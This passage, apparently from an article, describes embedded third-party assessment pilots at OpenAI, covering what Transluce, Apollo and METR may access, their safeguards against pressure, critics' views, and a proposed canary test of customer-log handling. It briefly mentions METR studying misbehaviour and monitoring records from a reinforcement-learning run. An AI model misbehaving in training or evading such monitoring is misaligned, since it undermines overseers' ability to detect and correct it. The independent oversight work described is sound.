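| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
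| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests and transcripts from earlier training and test runs |

None of these descriptions mentions customers' live conversations, which is reassuring for confidentiality but means the assessors can't show how well OpenAI handles its customers' alerts. Some users' words could still appear in the material, because Apollo may see training data and OpenAI's promise not to train on business customers' data without permission doesn't cover its consumer plans. The published terms don't settle whether Apollo would see consumers' chats.

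The assessors have some protection against pressure. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff take no payment from OpenAI during the six-week pilot, which starts in early December, and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask them to remove non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which covers a team of six over four months, says the team must have the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

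OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides on their requests for more access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

A future agreement could cover customers' logs without requiring anyone to open a real conversation. An assessor could set up a test customer, send requests containing unique invented phrases, then search the provider's storage and backups for those phrases. The assessor could also delete a record early to see whether anyone notices, and trigger an alert to check that employees receive only its category and severity. The test is convincing only if the provider doesn't know which customer is invented.
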